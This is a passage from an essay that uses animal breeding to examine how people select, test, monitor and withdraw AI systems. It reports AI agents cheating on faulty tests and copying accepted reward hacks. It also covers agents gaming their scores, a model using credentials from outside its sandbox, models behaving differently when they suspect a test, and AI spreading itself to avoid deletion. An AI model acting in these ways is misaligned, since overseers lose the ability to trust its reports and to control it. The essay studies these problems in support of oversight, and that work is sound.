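Breeding also tends to change how readily an animal does something without removing the motive. When researchers bred junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of people, the birds became calmer but were still as keen to perch and bathe in dust, according to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*. Maarten Boudry, who wrote *The Selfish Machine* with Simon Friederich, points out that dogs still sometimes bite and cattle still struggle when people try to kill them. He thinks AI developers should aim for something no breeder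 has achieved, a system without any trace of self-preservation. The developers' task may be easier than the breeders' because they don't have to overwrite a wild animal's instincts, but they do have to deal with whatever a model has picked up from human writing.

### Chickens bred for growth

Breeders of meat chickens got the traits they selected for. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports that the birds' growth rose from 25 g to 100 g a day in 50 years. According to *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, a type of chicken from 1957 weighed 0.90 kg at 56 days old, while one from 2005 weighed 4.20 kg. The newer bird also needed a third less feed for each kilogram it gained. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports that breast muscle has gone from about 9% of a young bird's weight to nearly 18%.

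The chickens' muscles outgrew their hearts and lungs, which made the birds more prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Many also have trouble walking. Knowles and colleagues assessed 51,000 chickens at about 40 days old and found that 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk at all, even though farms were already culling birds.

Breeding is only part of the explanation. *Welfare of broilers on farm* reports that slower-growing breeds are generally less prone to lameness, but the Danish study *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* also warns against assuming that fast growth inevitably causes heart failure.

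Nobody wanted lame chickens, but the lameness was visible to anyone who walked through a shed. It persisted because farmers sell chickens by weight, and the extra meat was worth more to them than the birds they lost. Better measurement alone would not have solved the problem, because the people choosing which birds to breed did not bear most of the harm.

In all these cases the breeders were more capable than the animals. A fox couldn't know that wagging its tail would decide whether it had cubs, so it couldn't fake tameness. Breeders could also make mistakes, such as producing lame chickens, without endangering anyone. Developers aren't guaranteed either advantage with an AI system that understands how they are judging it. Domestication might even run in the opposite direction one day. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that people would become to machines "what the horse and the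 dog are to man".

### Would competition select for selfish AI?

Developers choose which AI systems to build, but under pressure from rivals. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this pressure will matter more than developers' intentions. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet all three. Natural selection usually produces selfishness, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, with or without selfish intent.

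Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can also make money illegally, so other companies will be tempted to copy them. Systems that are hard to switch off will likewise tend to outlast those that are easy to replace. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could be extremely short, which would let selection act far more often than it does on animals.

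Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but reply that dog breeding does too. Most dogs are friendly because people stopped aggressive ones from breeding. Selection reliably produces selfishness only when it is blind, and people decide which AI systems to release. Competition can even make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust.

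The airline example works because the customers are on the plane. People who buy chicken don't suffer from the birds' bad legs, and they have put much less pressure on breeders. Customers would soon complain about an AI agent that cheated them, but they might not notice, or mind, if it cheated someone else on their behalf.

Hendrycks thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection is of little use here, because developers mostly select whatever keeps them competitive. This part of the dispute is largely about words. What matters is whether people remove a harmful trait faster than its advantages spread it. Suppose companies copy systems with some harmful trait 10% more often than others, because those systems perform better, and testers catch and discard a share *d* of them in each generation. The odds that a system has the trait are then multiplied in each generation by

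1.1 × (1 − *d*)

The trait spreads if testers catch less than about 9% of the systems that have it. If they catch 5%, a trait that starts in 1% of systems reaches half of them after about 100 generations. If they catch 20%, it dies out. But if the trait makes companies copy a system twice as often, testers have to catch more than half to stop it from spreading.

Selfishness might get harder to detect as systems become more capable, because a selfish system that understood the tests could hide it. Boudry and Friederich object that this is close to circular, since a system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. They are right that deception doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. But selfishness could come from human writing or a badly chosen training goal, and poor detection would then preserve it. Boudry and Friederich don't rule this out, but they set it aside because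 it wouldn't be natural selection.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Hendrycks accepts that deliberate selection could be powerful for a single system developed without competition, and that unprecedented global cooperation could hold natural selection back. Boudry and Friederich concede that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since armies may want lethal AI just as some breeders want vicious dogs. They also concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and is so hard to understand. Boudry says the exchange made him take evolutionary dangers more seriously. Friederich now worries less about them, but still worries about other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

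They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI "went feral". Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its breeding, so house cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves from computer to computer without permission, as viruses do, and competed for processing time and money. The copies that were best at spreading and avoiding deletion would become more common, regardless of what people wanted.

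People could also lose control of the selection without any system escaping. A company might feel unable to turn down the most profitable system because its competitors would use it, or unable to remove one that ran its payments or a power grid. Managers would still approve every new version, so the systems would count as domesticated, but they would have little choice about what to approve.

### How training differs from breeding

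Training gives developers much finer control than breeders have ever had.

| | Breeding | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What people select | animals that look or behave as they want | changes to a model's internal numbers that improve its score |
| How often | once a generation, about a year for foxes | after every batch of examples, often many thousands of times |
| How precisely | by choosing parents, whose genes come as a package | by adjusting each number separately |
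| What stays unseen | how the genes work, and any effect that nobody measures | what the numbers mean, and behaviour in situations that nobody tests |

A breeder who picks one male fox in 20 supplies at most about 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20). Yudkowsky and Soares explain that, for each batch of text, training calculates how a small change to each of a model's billions of numbers would affect its predictions. Developers can also go back to an earlier version of a model or put identical copies through thousands of different situations, which breeders can't do with a fox.

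Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution and training nevertheless both adjust hidden parts until the outward behaviour meets some requirement, so neither guarantees that the hidden parts work as anyone would like. Boudry and Friederich compare today's developers to breeders before the discovery of DNA, who could improve a crop without knowing how inheritance worked but sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

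Finer control also lets training fit a flawed measure more closely. Hendrycks notes that developers reward a model for saying what people believe is true, which isn't always what is true. If the people grading its answers are wrong about 5% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%, and one that gives whatever answers the graders believe will score 100%. A breeder could hardly select for so small a difference, but training can, and it would favour the model that repeats the graders' beliefs.

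### Reducing ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some of the best evidence that developers can remove unwanted traits. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, power seeking, flattering users and helping with harmful requests. They then had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce each failure in a small open model. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, training the model for about half an hour and checking its scores.

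Chen and colleagues measured progress by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

The agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the work took place. For example, a model that behaved honestly in 40% of tests before training and 91% afterwards would have closed 85% of the gap, or 51 of the 60 percentage points between 40% and 100%. The comparison is unfair to the human researchers, who had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results.

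For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Improvements from training against a single test didn't carry over to others, so the agents had to improve on three to five tests at once. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Closing 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore count as no progress, although the ordinary average would be 53%. If chicken breeders had scored growth, hearts and legs this way, faster growth could not have made up for bad legs.

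The method works only for failures someone has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues checked that the models hadn't got worse at mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but other abilities could have suffered. They note that fixing one failure can worsen another, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model and hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

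### Cheating that spread without any retraining

A system can also behave well in every test its developers run but badly around other AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

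Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when they could see a shared record in which the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. The agents' weights were the same in both conditions, so the increase didn't come from further training.

Rejecting the cheat had a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one of them in the record still cheated. A teammate's warning worked much better if it came before the system had accepted anything. Among warned agents, 20% copied a cheat with no label, while 82% copied one labeled "accepted".

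Vaid's main explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission. Just telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. The record also showed them a method that worked, which would help explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Neither explanation requires the agents to want power or be loyal to each other.

The results challenge the idea that people keep AI domesticated by controlling which systems get copied, because a habit spread between systems while the systems themselves stayed the same. This spread also met Hendrycks's three conditions, since the agents' solutions differed, other agents imitated them, and the automatic check favoured the cheats. But people made the check, so this was careless breeding rather than natural selection. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

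Training still made a difference. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model that Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is strong evidence that agents don't have to copy cheats, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has solved the problem. In another experiment that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

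In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, but when they moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. The results show that testing agents one at a time can miss behaviour that appears when they work together. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results can't show how often such cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use.

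### Who does the steering

Deliberate design is a much better reason to doubt the comparison with gorillas than AI's lack of an evolutionary past. Gorillas' ancestors could do nothing to make humans gentler, while developers can identify a bad trait in a model and greatly reduce it within days. The human record still shows what could happen if developers fail, because a very capable system with the wrong goals would be just as powerful whether it was designed or evolved. Developers might not look for a bad trait or, like the chicken breeders, might find it too profitable to give up.

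The advantage also depends on people continuing to do the designing. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the fully trained model that Anthropic released. People chose the ten failures, set the rules and could check the result. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that if AI systems gradually take over this kind of research, they could produce convincing but wrong evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

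Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems that improved themselves would plan the process rather than evolve blindly. That may be true, but if people didn't make the plans, they would have no more say in what came next than chimpanzees had in the evolution of humans. Using AI to find better training methods doesn't by itself put people in that position, but letting it also decide which traits to look for and whether the results are good enough would bring them much closer.

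## AI systems under human supervision

People can supervise AI systems by testing them before release, monitoring them in use, retraining them to correct faults, and withdrawing them if a fault is serious. Gorillas could never do any of this with humans. Supervision gives repeated chances to catch mistakes while people are still the stronger party. If it keeps working as AI systems become more capable, people won't end up in the gorillas' position.

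### Withdrawing Anthropic's best models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two newest and most powerful models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

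The withdrawal was fast because customers use both models by sending requests to Anthropic's servers and never hold a copy. The company could cut everyone off at once without having to outwit the models. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, the internal numbers needed to run them, anyone with enough computing power could have run their own copy, and an order to the developer couldn't have recalled those copies.

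People disagreed about whether the models needed to be withdrawn. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which weren't unique to its model.

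The legal basis was also doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export control law unprecedented. An executive order had just ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models, but the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that the letter imposed it anyway. The government was already in litigation with Anthropic, after the company refused to loosen contract terms barring the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The power to withdraw a model can therefore be effective even when it is used arbitrarily.

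Pressure to bring the models back built quickly. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. After two weeks the Commerce Secretary let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reports. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

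A company has weaker reasons than a government to withdraw a dangerous model. Suppose withdrawal would cost the company $200 million, and keeping the model in use carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion, of which the company would pay $10 billion. The company's expected loss from the disaster is $100 million, so it saves money by keeping the model running, even though the public would be better off without it because the expected loss to everyone is $1 billion. Competition gives the company more reason to keep the model running, because customers who leave for a rival may never come back. Chicken breeders faced a similar incentive.

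Of the four forms of supervision, withdrawal depends least on understanding the system, so it should hold up better than the others as the gap in capability grows, provided that people still control the computers. But the June case doesn't show whether people could withdraw a system that tried to prevent it, because the dispute Rozenshtein describes was entirely between people. Bostrom's point about chimpanzees at the off switch was that the more capable side sees the attempt coming, and the case didn't test that with either model.

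Withdrawing an AI system could also become impractical even if the system did not resist. Customers managed for 19 days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because they could use other models. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on one system and nothing else could do its work, switching it off might do more damage than the fault that prompted the order.

### What a good test result shows

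People can decide whether to withdraw a model only after someone finds a fault in it. In November 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to one of the withdrawn models, and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened test environment and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

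This is a large improvement in about five months. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

How much this matters depends on whether suspicion changes what the model does. Suppose the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, which happens in a share *q* of scenarios. Its rate of unwanted behaviour when it suspects nothing is then

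3.1% ÷ (1 − *q*)

If *q* is one half, the true rate is 6.2%, still far below that of Mythos 5. If *q* is nine tenths, the true rate is 31%, and most of the apparent improvement could come from the model recognising tests. This calculation assumes the worst case, since a model can mention that it may be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the rates in scenarios where the model voiced suspicion and those where it didn't. If the two rates were similar, the 3.1% would be much more reassuring, though a model can suspect a test without saying so.

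Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of testing and oversight affected their behavior. This problem therefore exists in at least some systems, and it will probably get worse as systems get better at working out their circumstances.

Tests can also become too easy. When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the model did so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that they could no longer measure how capable it was. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, who judged whether the model could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Staff who work with a model every day may well learn more about its weaknesses than any test would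 reveal. But outsiders can't easily check staff opinions, which are least dependable where the model's knowledge exceeds the staff's.

By the summer, even experts who had seen the confidential evidence weren't sure whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold the company had set in advance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold is useful only if people notice when a system reaches it, and in November people were still arguing about whether these models had.

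Tests can also come too late. Outside evaluators used to see a model shortly before its release, when training was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies use their most capable systems internally long before releasing them, so a system could do serious harm before outside evaluators test it.

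### Outsiders inside the companies

A company that tests its own products has an interest in the result. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their offices.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customers' data. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the companies they evaluate.

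Redactions can still remove much of the evidence behind an independent assessment. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

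A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the missing material could help other AI developers move faster. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White added. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

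Anthropic's reason has some merit. If the material would speed up every other developer, publishing it could widen the gap that supervision has to cover. But that concern applies much less to showing the report to a few legislators in confidence.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Goodfire studies the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

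Transluce is checking how good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff have six weeks. OpenAI approves which people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control of its report and can say publicly what OpenAI turned down. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models most likely to be ahead of the public ones. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

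Apollo faces a different restriction, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said OpenAI's new safety programme falls well short of this. Von Arx objected that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects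 to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Outside assessors such as METR mainly help the public learn what a company knows about its systems, which makes it harder for the company to ignore or hide a danger. But METR's staff are also human, so when a system's work is too difficult for Anthropic's researchers to judge, it will usually be too difficult for METR's staff.

### Watching systems at work and retraining them

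Monitoring a system in use can catch problems that tests miss, because the tasks are real. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how well they oversee their AI agents' actions, how much of their research AI does, and how they allocate their computing power. Publishing a measure of oversight would at least show whether oversight was keeping up with AI development.

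The first difficulty is the number of actions to review. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its staff review a random 1% of them. If an agent makes the same harmful mistake 300 times, reviewers have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once. A mistake that happens once has a 1% chance of being reviewed. If the agents take ten times as many actions and the company hires no new staff, reviewers see only 0.1% of actions, and a mistake has to happen about 3,000 times to have the same 95% chance of being seen. Random checks therefore work well for finding mistakes that agents make repeatedly, but are likely to miss rare ones, even if they are disastrous.

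Companies can use other AI systems to review everything, which solves the problem of volume but makes people dependent on the reviewers. Whether the reviewer is a person or an AI system, it has to recognise a harmful action. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that monitoring is getting more difficult as systems advance. Earlier that year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* predicted that unauthorised activity by AI agents inside companies would become harder to stop.

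Retraining has the best record of the four, but it can correct a system only as well as its graders can tell good work from bad. Apollo and OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users asked for.

Even so, the weaker party can sometimes judge the stronger, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku follows the rules, and a simple computer program can verify every step of a mathematical proof that no person could have discovered. Supervision should last longest in such work, and will fail sooner where nobody can check the answer for years, as with advice on economic policy or on whether the next AI system is safe to build.

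Outside reviewers also have less time as AI development speeds up. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Suppose a company replaces its main model every six months and an outside review takes four months, as Apollo's does. The findings arrive two months before the model is replaced. If the company starts replacing its models every three months, the findings arrive a month after the model has been replaced, and they apply to its successor only if it has the same faults.

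### Limits on how far AI may get ahead

All these difficulties get worse as the gap grows, so one response is to limit it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web, reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

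Such a rule would require developers to stop until supervisors caught up, whereas supervisors now have to keep up with whatever developers build. A company that wanted a more capable model would then have a strong reason to pay for better supervision.

The rule needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A model reads text it wasn't trained on and gives a probability to each possible next word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. If it gave the right word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity would be 10.

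Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own losses, but argues that loss is a poor limit by itself. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. Companies could also change the number by training or measuring differently. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

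The figures support Kaplan's first point. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of them alongside scores on a general capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model's loss may fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is worth tracking, since it has begun to fall quickly again.

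The two companies disagree less than this suggests. According to Kaplan, Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would also combine several measures, including how well systems can get past monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Those two measures seem more relevant here than perplexity because they bear directly on whether people can still supervise a system.

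Agreeing on a measure would still leave the problem of enforcement. Each company calculates its losses with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. Whaling nations also reported their own catches, and the Soviet Union falsified its figures. Embedded assessors could check the companies' figures, if their contracts let them publish the result. Companies that hadn't signed an agreement would be free to overtake those that had. Stratfor made the same complaint about the June restrictions.

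### Lasting control or extra time

Whether supervision can keep people from ending up like gorillas depends on whether it improves as fast as the need for it grows. For example, people might be able to check twice as much AI work as they need to now, while the amount they need to check doubles every year. If their ability to check grows by 50% a year, they fall behind after ln 2 ÷ ln (2 ÷ 1.5), or about 2.4 years. If better tools raise that growth to 80% a year, they fall behind after about 6.6 years. To avoid falling behind at all, they must improve their ability to check as fast as the need grows, or slow the growth of the need to match. Nobody can measure either quantity this precisely, but the example shows how people could supervise AI well today and still lose control later.

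In 2026 people could still supervise AI systems in the ways that matter most, so they were not yet in the position that gorillas are in relative to humans. A government had a leading company's two most powerful models switched off in an afternoon, and the company cut one kind of bad behaviour in its next model by more than 90%. So Carlsmith's main reason for doubting the comparison with apes, that people control how they build AI, was sound when he gave it and still is.

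Evidence from the same year also suggests that supervision is falling behind. Systems more often treat a situation as a possible test, some of the best tests are no longer informative, and experts can't agree on whether a model has crossed a warning line. People can usually recover from faults in current systems even when they find them late, because the faults are small. That would change if a single undetected fault could end people's control, because people can keep correcting mistakes only if they survive each one with their power intact.

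Extra time is useful if people spend it building better ways to check AI systems, or agreeing on limits while they can still enforce them. It is much less useful if they come to depend on systems they can't judge, as institutions might once they need people less. One practical precaution is to keep an older, better-understood system ready to replace the newest one, so that the newest can be withdrawn without too much disruption. Companies can arrange this backup far more easily before they rely on the newest system.
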